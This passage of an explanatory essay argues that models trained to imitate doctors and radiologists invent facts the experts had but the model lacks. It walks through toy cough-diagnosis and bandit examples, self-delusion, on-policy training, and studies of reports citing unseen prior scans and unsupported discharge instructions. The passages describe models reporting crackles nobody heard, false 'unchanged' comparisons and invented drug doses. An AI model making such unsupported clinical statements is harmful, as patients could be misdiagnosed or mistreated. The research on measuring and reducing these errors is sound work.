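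Imitation training also doesn't account for the value of a question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a shopping game in which an assistant must work out which item a customer means. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question deducts 0.1. With two possible items, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one good question and then answering correctly earns 0.9. If the question deducted 1.5 points instead, guessing would be better. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations would still ask, because the training loss treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer alike, as mismatches with the demonstrator. In the cough example, the loss likewise doesn't reflect that missing pneumonia is worse than an unnecessary trip to the clinic.

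The demonstrator in that game was a program that knew which item the customer meant but kept asking questions until the customer's replies had ruled out all the others. An informed expert can therefore produce good training data by asking for everything the learner would need, but doctors who have just listened to a patient's chest have no reason to ask about what they already heard.

Models quickly learn to ask questions when the experts ask them in the right places. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned two small models, one each from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, on conversations about company finances. Some of the users' questions were ambiguous, and the recorded reply to those was a request for clarification. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards they asked on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns, and they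 became only 1 or 2 percentage points worse at answering clear questions directly. The models could learn when to ask because the ambiguity was in the visible text, whereas nothing in the cough log shows which patients still need a chest examination.

### Why the failure is silent

Gao thinks the worst feature of this failure is that it is silent. Developers might try to put everything the expert knew into the model's input, but if they forget something, the model will fill the gap with a guess without alerting them.

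Developers also can't tell from the log that a deciding fact is missing. If doctors at a second clinic had no stethoscopes and announced pneumonia to a random 30% of patients with this cough, their log would look just like the first clinic's, and a model trained on it would have the same probabilities and the same loss. Yet only the first clinic's replies would vary because of what the doctors heard. To tell the clinics apart, a developer would need information from outside the log, such as X-rays taken afterwards or an interview with the doctors.

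### Doctors who hedge or describe what they find

Real doctors hedge, and a model trained on their words will hedge too. But a doctor's hedges reflect the doubt that remains after the examination. Suppose 80% of patients with crackles have pneumonia, patients with clear chests never have it, and doctors say "This is probably pneumonia" whenever they hear crackles. The doctors are right 80% of the time when they say this. The model says the same thing to a random 30% of patients, and only 24% of those patients have pneumonia.

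Doctors also describe their findings as they examine a patient. *Online Commentary in Primary Care and Emergency Room Settings* gives examples such as ["I don't see any fluid"]. If the description comes before the reply the model learns to produce, the deciding fact is in the visible text and the argument doesn't apply.

The placement matters because the model will also copy a description inside the reply. If the doctors say "I can hear some crackling on the right, so this is pneumonia", the model will report crackling to 30% of patients without having listened to any of them. Gao's two steps are then visible in the text, first the invented finding and then the diagnosis drawn from it.

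Doctors also comment mainly on signs that are absent or mild, according to *Online Commentary in Primary Care and Emergency Room Settings*. In an extreme case, doctors might always mention a clear chest and never mention crackles before giving the diagnosis. A model could then learn that silence about the chest means pneumonia. That would work on transcripts of clinic visits, but nobody describes the chest in an online chat, so the model would diagnose everyone there with pneumonia.

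### Clues in the text and habits from other training

The visible text often contains clues to the hidden fact. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients mention that it hurts to breathe in, and 55% of those have crackles, compared with 5% of the rest. If a model draws its replies at random, using this clue makes it right about 70% of the time, compared with 58% without it, and lowers its unavoidable loss from 0.88 bits to 0.64. If the text fully revealed the fact, the unavoidable loss would be zero and the model could match the doctors.

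Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own setting. A mathematics problem determines its solution, so a capable enough student could work out what the teacher was shown. Swamy proves that a learner can also eventually match the expert when a long enough history reveals the hidden context.

Real logs also don't contain 1,000 identical messages, so the model has to generalise from patients who wrote similar things, and it starts from what it learned in pretraining. The pretraining text may include many statements that a doctor should listen to the chest of someone with a cough and a fever, and a short round of fine-tuning might not erase what the model learned from them. The model might also memorise individual patients, which would push its training loss below the supposedly unavoidable level without improving its predictions for new patients.

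The replies attached to unfamiliar examples may matter most. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that when language models make things up, they mimic the replies paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those replies were flat diagnoses, the model would tend to give unfamiliar patients flat diagnoses too. If enough of them were replies like "I can't tell without seeing you", the model could learn to say that instead.

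Fine-tuning may make a model less likely to invent things. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, relays an argument from John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. A reader replied that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, fine-tuned models invented less than the pretrained models they came from. The averaging argument is compatible with that result, since it describes the behavior that training on a log leads to and doesn't depend on the model having behaved better beforehand.

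### When the model knows more than the expert

The model may also know something that the expert had to look up. In that case, Gao argues, it will copy the expert's questions and then ignore the answers wherever the expert lacked the knowledge to use them. A doctor who can't remember whether two drugs are safe together may write "Let me check with the pharmacist", and a model that has memorised the interaction will learn to write the same thing. Goldberg expects a similar problem in models trained on another model's answers. They may learn to say "I don't know" about facts they know.

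Gao considers this less dangerous than overconfidence, though it wastes time and can make a model look less capable than it is. A single model can have both problems. Trained on the same doctor's log, it could hedge about a drug interaction it can reliably identify, then in the next conversation diagnose pneumonia in a patient whose chest nobody has examined.

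## How one guess shapes the rest of a conversation

After a model guesses a diagnosis, the guess becomes part of the text it continues. In the training logs, the earlier lines came from doctors who had examined the patient, so what followed depended on a real finding. The model continues from its own guess in the same way, although no finding supports it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. They open with an invented chat in which a fast-food assistant tells a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects the assistant, saying it's tacos, and the assistant agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks.

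### The prize and the frog

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows its location always opens the right one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts the expert's rounds well. It gives each box a probability of 50% until the expert opens one, and then it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. But when the model chooses a box itself, it does so at random. Suppose it opens box 1. Every record of someone opening box 1 ends with a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

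The mistake comes from confusing conditioning with intervention. Conditioning means looking only at the cases where something happened and checking what else was true in them. Intervention means making the thing happen, regardless of what usually causes it, and working out what follows. If people in the street are carrying umbrellas, it's probably raining, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

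Write $h$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for what the model has said or done, and $o$ for what it has observed since. Researchers mark an intervention with "do". The two ways of updating are

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(o \mid h, a)$$

$$P(h \mid do(a), o) \propto P(h)\,P(o \mid h, a)$$

The two formulas differ only in $P(a \mid h)$, the probability that an expert who knew $h$ would have done $a$. That term is evidence about $h$ if an expert chose the action, but it is misleading if the model chose it. If the model already knows $h$, both formulas give the same answer, so a patient who pastes in a chest X-ray report removes much of the problem. Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to a theory of why people can't tickle themselves. In that theory, the brain sends a copy of each movement command to the senses, which use it to discount the touch.

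### Crackles that nobody heard

In the cough case, suppose the doctors say "I hear crackles" or "Your chest is clear" before they give the diagnosis. The model will then write "I hear crackles" to a random 30% of new patients. Every doctor who said those words diagnosed pneumonia, so the model now gives pneumonia a probability of 100%, even though the chance that this patient has crackles is still 30%.

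If the model treated the sentence as its own act, it would still give pneumonia 30% and a cold 70%. The conversation would be strange, because after announcing crackles the model would usually diagnose a cold. Its randomly drawn diagnoses would be right no more often than before. But the model would still be uncertain, so the patient's next answer could change its diagnosis.

Suppose the model asks whether it hurts to breathe in, and the patient says no. As before, assume that 55% of patients with that pain have crackles, compared with 5% of those without it. A model that treats its own sentence as an intervention correctly lowers its estimate of the probability of crackles from 30% to 5%. The ordinary model's estimate stays at 100%, because no doctor in the log reported crackles that weren't there.

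Real doctors make mistakes. If they report crackles in 95% of the chests that have them and 5% of those that don't, the sentence is 19 times as likely when crackles are present as when they are absent. The ordinary model then starts at 89% and drops to 50% when the patient says no, which is still ten times the correct figure.

Chat software marks which side wrote each message, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the training log, every message on the doctor's side came from a real doctor, so the model was never trained on an example of that side guessing.

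Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the other party's messages reveal a lot about the hidden fact and large when they are ambiguous and the model can't find out more. They didn't measure the effect in a language model, so their work explains how self-delusion would arise in a medical chat but not how common it is.

### A losing bet that looks better each time

A simulation of this effect uses a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates the expert without being told which arm is best.

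In one run of 20 pulls, arm 1 was the best, but the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five times. It didn't switch because it counted each of its own pulls as evidence that arm 3 was best. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when it isn't, so each pull counts as 6 to 1 evidence for arm 3, while a loss is only 3 to 1 evidence against it. Each losing pull doubles the odds on arm 3 compared with arm 1. If the model treats its pulls as interventions, a loss cuts those odds to a third. All three runs with that correction ended mostly on arm 1, compared with one of the three runs without it.

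Swamy tested a similar machine over 2,000 pulls, with 100 trials for each setting. After each pull, the learner received a sometimes false signal of whether the arm was right. In the settings where imitating recorded data failed, the learner picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it matched the expert in only about one episode in five. A slight change in the expert's error rate or the signal's reliability could make imitation fail where it had worked. Imitation worked across more settings when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the arithmetic, because each pull by a careless expert is weaker evidence.

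### Why on-policy training helps

On-policy training, in which the model learns from feedback on its own output, can remove the false evidence. Suppose the model writes "I hear crackles" to a random 30% of patients, and a doctor who has examined each patient writes the next line. Only 30% of the patients told this have crackles, so the doctor tells 30% of them "This is pneumonia" and the rest "This is a cold." From these examples, the model learns that its own sentence carries no information about the patient's chest.

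Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The loss depends on what the expert would have done at that point, but the interaction continues from what the model did.

A recorded log shows only what followed the doctor's words. If the model opens with "I hear crackles" where the doctor said "Your chest is clear", the log doesn't show how the visit would have continued. Borrowing the continuation from another visit, where the doctor did report crackles, brings the problem back, because that patient really had crackles. Even a log of every possible conversation wouldn't help. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

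Swamy proves that, under certain conditions, a learner trained by on-policy imitation approaches the expert's average reward per step as the episode gets longer. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout the episode, and the history must eventually reveal it well enough to act on. The expert must be able to repair any early mistake while losing only a limited amount of reward, and the learner's errors must shrink towards zero. The guarantee for imitation from recorded data is much weaker because its bound adds up all the errors from the start, and on some problems the learner does as badly as that bound allows.

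More history can make a cloned model worse. Swamy trained a simulated cheetah to run at a target speed. Only the expert knew that speed, but the learner was told whether it was running too fast or too slow. Behaviour cloning performed worse with the last five steps as input than with only the current one. DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached, did not decline sharply with the longer input. The averages cover only four runs, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer transcript will fix a model trained on logs.

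### Recovering what the expert saw

On-policy imitation can't help if nothing the learner observes reveals the hidden fact in time. Weihs and colleagues tested this with the doors described earlier. Only the expert knows which door has the large reward, and a fixed code gives a smaller, safe reward. Methods that only imitated the expert, including DAgger, scored −0.59, while reinforcement learning alone scored 0.

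Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the best possible score without knowing the good door. It trains an extra part of the model purely to imitate the expert. Where that part can reproduce the expert's choices, the model learns mainly by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mainly from the reward. The method therefore needs a reward as well as an expert, and Weihs and colleagues say it still needs testing on natural language.

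They also varied how far the expert could see in a grid world where the learner searched for a goal. Learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw as far as they did. Letting the expert see even slightly further made the learners much worse, although the largest gaps between expert and learner sight didn't always produce the worst learners.

Self-driving research has a more encouraging case. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a driving program in a simulator, giving it a map of every lane, traffic light, car and pedestrian nearby. They then used this program as the teacher for a student program that had one forward-facing camera, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". The table shows how often the student reached its destination in a new town with new weather.

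| How the student learned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating the original autopilot's recorded drives | 20% |
| Imitating the informed teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| As above, plus the teacher's answers on the student's own drives | 64% |
| Recorded drives, with the teacher's answer for every possible command | 96% |
| Both kinds of extra answer | 100% |

The student could succeed because the camera image shows most of what the map shows. But the informed teacher helped only when it provided extra answers, either for the student's own mistakes or for turns that nobody had taken. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to a lack of deliberately disturbed drives in the training data. The test didn't count collisions or running red lights as failures.

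A student that drives by camera learns less well from a teacher that reacts to things the camera doesn't show. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed a driving teacher so that it ignored pedestrians and cars outside the student's view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for uncertainty. A student trained on its drives scored 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres, compared with 22.5 for a similar student trained on the old teacher's drives. On much shorter routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The new teacher drove no better or worse than the old one, so the student improved because the drives it learned from depended less on things it couldn't see. The experiment changed visibility and caution together, so it can't separate their effects.

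In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) draw a general rule from the driving and door experiments. A teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what the student will perceive in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. In a conversation, the student model can also ask for information. A patient can type out which painkillers they take, so that fact needn't stay hidden. The model can't get the sound of the patient's lungs this way, but it can ask them to see someone who will listen to their chest.

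On-policy training may still not teach the model to request an examination, because doctors who have already listened to the chest have no reason to request one. The model would stop using the crackles it invented as evidence, but it would still diagnose pneumonia in a random 30% of patients.

### Weak students and noisy experts

Two theories from 2026 explain why on-policy training often beats fine-tuning for language models, and each applies to a different problem. Zhang and colleagues study student models that can't represent the expert's behaviour, for instance because they are much smaller. The student may then be unable to produce the expert's usual reply, while the best reply it can produce seldom appears in the expert's examples.

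They measure this with $C$, the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives to a reply and the probability that the expert gives to it. In the worst case, a student trained on $N$ recorded examples falls short of the best possible reward by at least roughly

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{C \log |\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn. If the expert gives the reply the student needs only once in a thousand times, the student may need about a thousand times as many examples. This problem arises even with single replies, where no earlier mistake can build up.

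In the on-policy version, the student writes a reply and the expert scores it by the probability that it would have written the same reply. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if the expert's scores follow the quality of the replies, or depart from it only in ways that the student can't exploit. In practice, the choice of expert also matters. The same small model improved from 25.0% to 32.8% on competition mathematics with one expert, but only to 27.1% with another of the same size.

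The examining doctor would not meet this condition, because a doctor who has just heard crackles would almost never say "Come in and let me listen to your chest." The doctor would therefore give that reply a very low score, even though it is the safest one for a model that has only text.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study experts that the student can represent but that sometimes make random errors. They treat an expert with different observations as a separate problem, closer to the one Zhang and colleagues study. The recorded data needed to match the error-free expert can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of the expert's steps that are noise and $H$ is the number of steps in the task. If a tenth of the steps are noise, that factor is about 240 for a 50-step task and 46,000 for a 100-step task. If the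 student can query the same noisy expert on-policy, the number of queries it needs grows only with a power of $H$.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small models to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, using an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token. Fine-tuning and standard on-policy methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Their own versions, in which the student always continues with its most likely token, reached perfect accuracy.

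Treating hidden context as noise would be dangerous. One algorithm for handling unknown errors assumes that the true expert always gives the same answer to the same input. In the cough log, 70% of the replies to identical messages are "This is a cold". The algorithm could treat the other 30% as errors, and the resulting model would miss every case of pneumonia.

### What a consultation allows

A medical conversation meets some of these assumptions. Crackles usually last through a ten-minute chat, so the hidden fact stays fixed, as Swamy's proof requires. Good questions can also uncover much of a patient's history, but not every examination finding. And with only a stored log, there is no doctor to say how the conversation should continue after the model's own mistakes.

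The slot machine also gives feedback after every pull, while a patient usually can't tell during the chat that a diagnosis is wrong. The evidence may come days later, when the fever gets worse or an X-ray shows pneumonia, and it may never reach the model. Long-term care is closer to the theory. If a model helps manage someone's blood pressure over several months, the next reading can show that a dose is too low, and the doctor can raise it.

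A consultation most seriously violates the assumption that early mistakes can be repaired. Swamy's guarantee covers average performance over a very long episode, so ten bad pulls hardly matter among 2,000. In the English part of MedDialog, the doctor replies only once. A patient who reads "This is a cold" may close the chat and stay at home before the model can ask about the chest.

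## Radiology reports and discharge summaries that cite unseen records

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray usually compares it with the patient's last one and writes something like "no change in the small effusion on the left" (an effusion is fluid around the lung). Datasets for training report-writing models often pair that sentence with the new image alone. A model trained on the pair learns to write "no change" without seeing the earlier image.

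Radiology reports that cite unseen scans pose the same problem as consultation logs in which the doctor never mentions a stethoscope finding, but the problem is much easier to study in radiology. A clinician would have to read each reply in a consultation log to tell whether it depended on something unseen. In an X-ray report, the missing item is usually an earlier scan, and radiologists refer to it with a small set of words such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". Researchers can count those words. They can also delete them from the training reports or add the earlier scan to the model's input, then check whether the model's reports change. If a model has received only one image, any comparison it writes with an earlier scan is unsupported, even if it happens to be true.

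The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models that are now obsolete, so their error rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful because they compare similar models trained on different data.

### How often radiologists mention earlier scans

*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) found that 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, contain at least one of 18 keywords that can signal a reference to an earlier scan. This slightly overstates how many reports make such a reference, because the most common keyword, "change", also appears in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which don't require an earlier scan. "Unchanged" appears in 28.5% of reports and "prior" in 24.8%.

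If the averaging argument is right, a model trained on these pairs will write "unchanged" about as often as radiologists did for similar images. The model may be able to guess from the image that earlier scans exist, since a patient with a chest tube has probably had an X-ray before, but it often can't tell what those scans showed.

Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a small language model to mark each word as "keep" or "remove". Running the model on the whole collection cut the number of keywords by 68.3%, from 259,376 to 82,074. The model also damaged some sentences. In one report, the radiologist wrote that a mass in the right lung might reflect changes after radiotherapy, but that they couldn't rule out a recurrence of cancer. The edited version lost both the radiotherapy explanation and the word "recurrence".

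Some references can't simply be deleted. If a report's only comment on the heart is "heart size is stable", deleting it leaves no information about the heart. A radiologist and two medical students edited the test reports by hand, under instructions to replace such phrases with a description of the heart as it looked in the current image.

Ramesh and colleagues then used the edited reports to retrain a system that picks the existing reports or sentences that best match a new X-ray, rather than writing its own text. If it picks one containing "stable", it attributes one patient's history to another. After retraining, its output was slightly closer to the hand-edited test reports. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the best score rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. Some of that gain may have come from avoiding words that the editors had removed from the test reports.

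### Deleting the references

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) trained RadTex, a model that learns to read X-rays by predicting each word of a report from the image and the words before or after it. When they trained it on the original reports, 43.0% of the reports it generated referred to an earlier exam that it had never received. After they deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" (which also matches "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the model, these false references fell by 99.8%.

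The study used the same word filter to delete words from the training data and to count them in the model's output, so the result mainly shows that the model stopped using words it no longer saw. A sample report from the final model still implies an earlier scan, describing the outline of the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentioning a "residual" effusion.

The deletion reduced clinical accuracy by 4.0%, measured by an F1 score, which falls when a model reports findings that aren't there or misses ones that are. In a separate comparison, deleting the references slightly improved how well the image-reading part of the model recognised nine conditions, from a score of 78.7 to 79.3. The model may therefore have recognised as many findings as before but reported fewer of them, since each deleted sentence could also have contained a finding about the current image. Quigley and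 colleagues suggest that rewriting the sentences might reduce accuracy less than deleting them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to deletion in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. A model that has never read a valid comparison can't write one, even when a hospital supplies the earlier scan. Doctors need those comparisons to know whether a treatment is working.

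### Training against the references

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the original reports as examples of what not to write. They selected MIMIC-CXR reports containing the string "compar" and asked GPT-4 to edit each one line by line. GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and dropped lines such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", which contain no clear information about the current scan. This produced 19,806 pairs of original and edited reports.

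Their starting model combined an image reader with Meta's Llama 2 7B and had learned to write reports from MIMIC-CXR by ordinary next-token prediction. They trained it further with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Write $x$ for the X-ray and any background text, $y_w$ for the edited report and $y_l$ for the original. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

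where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ was 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the edited report and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.626. Ordinary fine-tuning would reward only the first of those changes.

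The two reports in a pair share many correct lines, and the standard loss also lowers the probability of the original version of those lines. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying the log-probabilities of lines unrelated to earlier exams by a weight, $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ of 1 gives the standard loss, and a $\gamma$ of 0 ignores those lines.

Every version was tested on 1,383 X-ray studies, and references were counted using a list of 43 word fragments. A radiologist or trainee radiologist also checked the reports for 33 studies without knowing which model had written each one.

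| Training | Lines per report citing earlier exams (word search) | Reports citing one (word search) | Lines per report (expert count, 33 studies) | Reports with a serious error (33 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.97 | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.97 | 61% |
| Preference training, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.52 | 64% |
| Preference training, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.30 | 85% |
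| Preference training, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.39 | 70% |

Preference training reduced the references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8 when counted by word search, and by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.2 when counted by the experts. The word search agreed with the experts on 135 of 165 reports and tended to overcount in the rest. The version with the fewest references also had the most reports with serious errors, although it had only seven more than the starting model on 33 studies.

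Fine-tuning on the edited reports barely reduced the references. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem and that the preference loss is necessary. Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that the editing left too many references in the data. All the training reports had been chosen for containing "compar", and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references. The edited reports still had about 1.17 lines each that cited an earlier exam. A model that imitates such reports should write about as many, and the fine-tuned model wrote 1.28. Nearly all of RadTex's references disappeared when its training data contained almost none that the filter could detect.

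The prompts in this experiment included the report's "comparison" section where there was one. That section can reveal that an earlier exam took place, so the model didn't always invent the exam, but it still had no access to the exam's findings.

### Giving the model the earlier scans

Developers can also restore the missing context, as Kang, Lee and colleagues did in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025). They fine-tuned two copies of Google's medical model MedGemma-4B on reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. One copy received a single image per report. The other also received other views, the reason for the exam, the technique and up to two earlier studies with their reports. If the dataset had no earlier study for a patient, the prompt didn't ask for a comparison.

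They then tested both copies without any of the extra context and searched the reports for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison.

| Section of the report | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (what the image shows) | 22.9% of 2,668 reports | 10.7% |
| Impression (the conclusion) | 43.8% of 3,955 reports | 25.8% |

This is close to the comparison needed to show that hidden context causes unsupported statements. The two copies started from the same model and were trained to write the same reports, but only one was given much of what the radiologists had seen. That copy could learn that comparisons belong in reports where an earlier study is available.

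The experiment changed several kinds of context together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the earlier scans. The word list also includes "new", "increased" and "persistent", which don't always refer to an earlier exam. This may account for some of the remaining 10.7% and 25.8%, as may missing scans. A radiologist could have compared the image with a scan from another hospital that wasn't in the archive, or with a third, older study that the prompt left out.

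Training the model with context had little effect on the quality of the reports it later wrote without context. On the main test set, the score for clinical content changed from 40.2 to 40.6 for findings and from 52.7 to 51.6 for impressions. When the model had context in both training and testing, the scores were 43.4 and 57.1. But more context didn't always help. When Kang and colleagues trained a smaller model, CheXagent-3B, to write impressions with all the available context, it often wrote only a word or two, such as "Pneumonia".

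They also tested a third model, Lingshu-7B. Without context, the largest of the three scored lowest and the smallest scored highest. With context, the order reversed for findings. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason, but the results don't suggest that a larger model can make up for a missing scan.

In 2026, Li and colleagues still describe false comparisons as frequent in automatic systems. They warn that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to unnecessary procedures. Their remedy works as the model writes and requires no retraining. They compare the model's internal activity on pairs of reports with and without references to the past, and use the differences to find a direction in that activity associated with such references. They then try to remove anything related to the medical findings from that direction, and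 steer the model away from what remains. Developers can turn the steering off when an earlier scan is available.

In tests on BiomedGPT, a classifier's average score for references to the past fell about 20%, from 0.237 to 0.189, while clinical accuracy rose from an F1 score of 0.224 to 0.321. The reduction in the classifier's score reached 37.3% on data from other sources. The method was harder to apply to LLaVA-Med, which processes images differently.

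*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) includes physicians' notes on one set of 22 generated reports. The physicians noted unsupported comparisons with earlier exams in 8 reports and invented or wrong content in 13. The sample is tiny, and the paper calls for a larger study with blinded radiologists before anyone makes clinical claims. None of these tests measures how often the strongest general models of 2026 make the same mistake.

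### Where the contents of a discharge summary come from

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary covering the illness, the treatment and what should happen next. According to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the information may be spread across admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and test results. If a dataset pairs the summary with only some of those documents, the rest are hidden from a model trained on it.

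In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (2022), Ando, Okumura and colleagues measured how much of the information in discharge summaries is missing from the daily notes on the patient's stay. They split 24 summaries from five Japanese hospitals into 772 short segments, each with one piece of medical information, and used a program to search the notes for matching word pairs. For the 408 segments with few matches, a language-processing researcher and two medical professionals checked whether the notes contained the same information in other words.

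They found that 38.7% of the segments came from outside those notes, and 87% of the summaries contained at least one such segment. The patient's older records supplied 43.3% of the outside material, and referral letters supplied 18.4%. Another 10.9% came from no document. This group included the doctor's reasoning, plans for after discharge and remarks such as "able to eat". In the part of the summary about the hospital stay, 29.9% of the outside material had no written source.

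The daily notes lacked 52.9% of the segments that stated a diagnosis, compared with 36.9% of those that described past events or the patient's condition. These figures are approximate because an imperfect classifier assigned the categories. They still suggest that a model trained on the notes alone would often have to supply a diagnosis that the notes don't state, though it could sometimes infer the diagnosis from their contents.

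The share of outside material ranged from 23.1% at one hospital to 59.6% at another. Ando and colleagues attributed the variation to differences in the hospitals' record systems. They predicted that a model trained to write summaries from the daily notes alone would produce many unsupported statements, but they didn't train one. They recommended that a person edit every machine-written summary.

### Cleaning 100 discharge instructions by hand

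Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested that prediction on a related document, the plain-language instructions that American patients take home. They paired each set of instructions with one section of the patient's record, the "brief hospital course". Two sixth-year German medical students who already worked in a hospital compared 100 sets of doctor-written instructions with the matching sections and marked every statement the section didn't support.

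They marked 286 statements, or 2.86 per summary. Of these, 271 were unsupported and 15 contradicted the source text. The most common specific types were unsupported medical conditions (52) and unsupported times (35).

Most of these statements were probably true. The doctors could use the rest of the record and what they knew about the patient, while the annotators had only one section. Hegselmann and colleagues say that this restriction probably inflated the count and that readers usually shouldn't treat the statements as doctors' errors. But for a model that receives only that section, the section is the right standard, because the model can't see the other information the doctors used.

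The annotators then removed or replaced the marked statements, giving the researchers an original and a cleaned version of the same 100 examples. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Meta's Llama 2 70B on each version. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples in its prompt. Each setup produced summaries for the same 20 new cases, and the annotators marked them without being told which model had written each one.

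| Model and examples | Unsupported or wrong statements per summary | Key facts missing per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The Llama model trained on the doctors' original text made 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, nearly as many as the doctors' 2.86. Training on cleaned examples reduced that by about 40%, to 1.55, without making the model leave out more key facts. The remaining unsupported statements must have other causes, such as models' general tendency to fill gaps. GPT-4 with no examples did better than either Llama model, and giving it five original examples seems to have made it slightly worse.

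In one case invented as an illustration, the source text showed that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug, but didn't support any particular dose. The model trained on original examples wrote instructions to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, while the model trained on cleaned examples wrote instructions to continue medications as before. Both also included an unsupported instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

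The differences are uncertain because there were only 20 cases. Llama's totals were 52 statements with original examples and 31 with cleaned ones, and the number per summary varied widely. GPT-4's totals were 14, 8 and 9, so a few statements could change their order. The annotators also often disagreed before discussing their answers. On average, both had independently marked 1.55 of the 2.86 statements in each doctor-written summary, and 0.67 of the 1.14 in each machine-written one.

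Hegselmann and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, LED, on tens of thousands of uncleaned examples. LED scored highest on automatic measures of overlap with the doctors' wording, and GPT-4, given no examples, scored among the lowest. But the two annotators rated GPT-4's summaries significantly better on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. As in the ChatDoctor test, scoring by similarity to the doctor's text can reward a model for copying unsupported statements.

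Annotators took between 12 and 18 minutes per summary to find these statements. With its best prompt, GPT-4 found only about a fifth of the statements the annotators had marked in the doctor-written summaries, and most of the passages it flagged were ones they hadn't marked.

### From reports to conversation

The experiments with MedGemma and Llama 2 support the second step in the argument about consultation logs, which is that training a model to imitate experts without giving it the facts they knew leads it to make unfounded statements. In both, changing the training data reduced such statements by roughly 40 to 50%.

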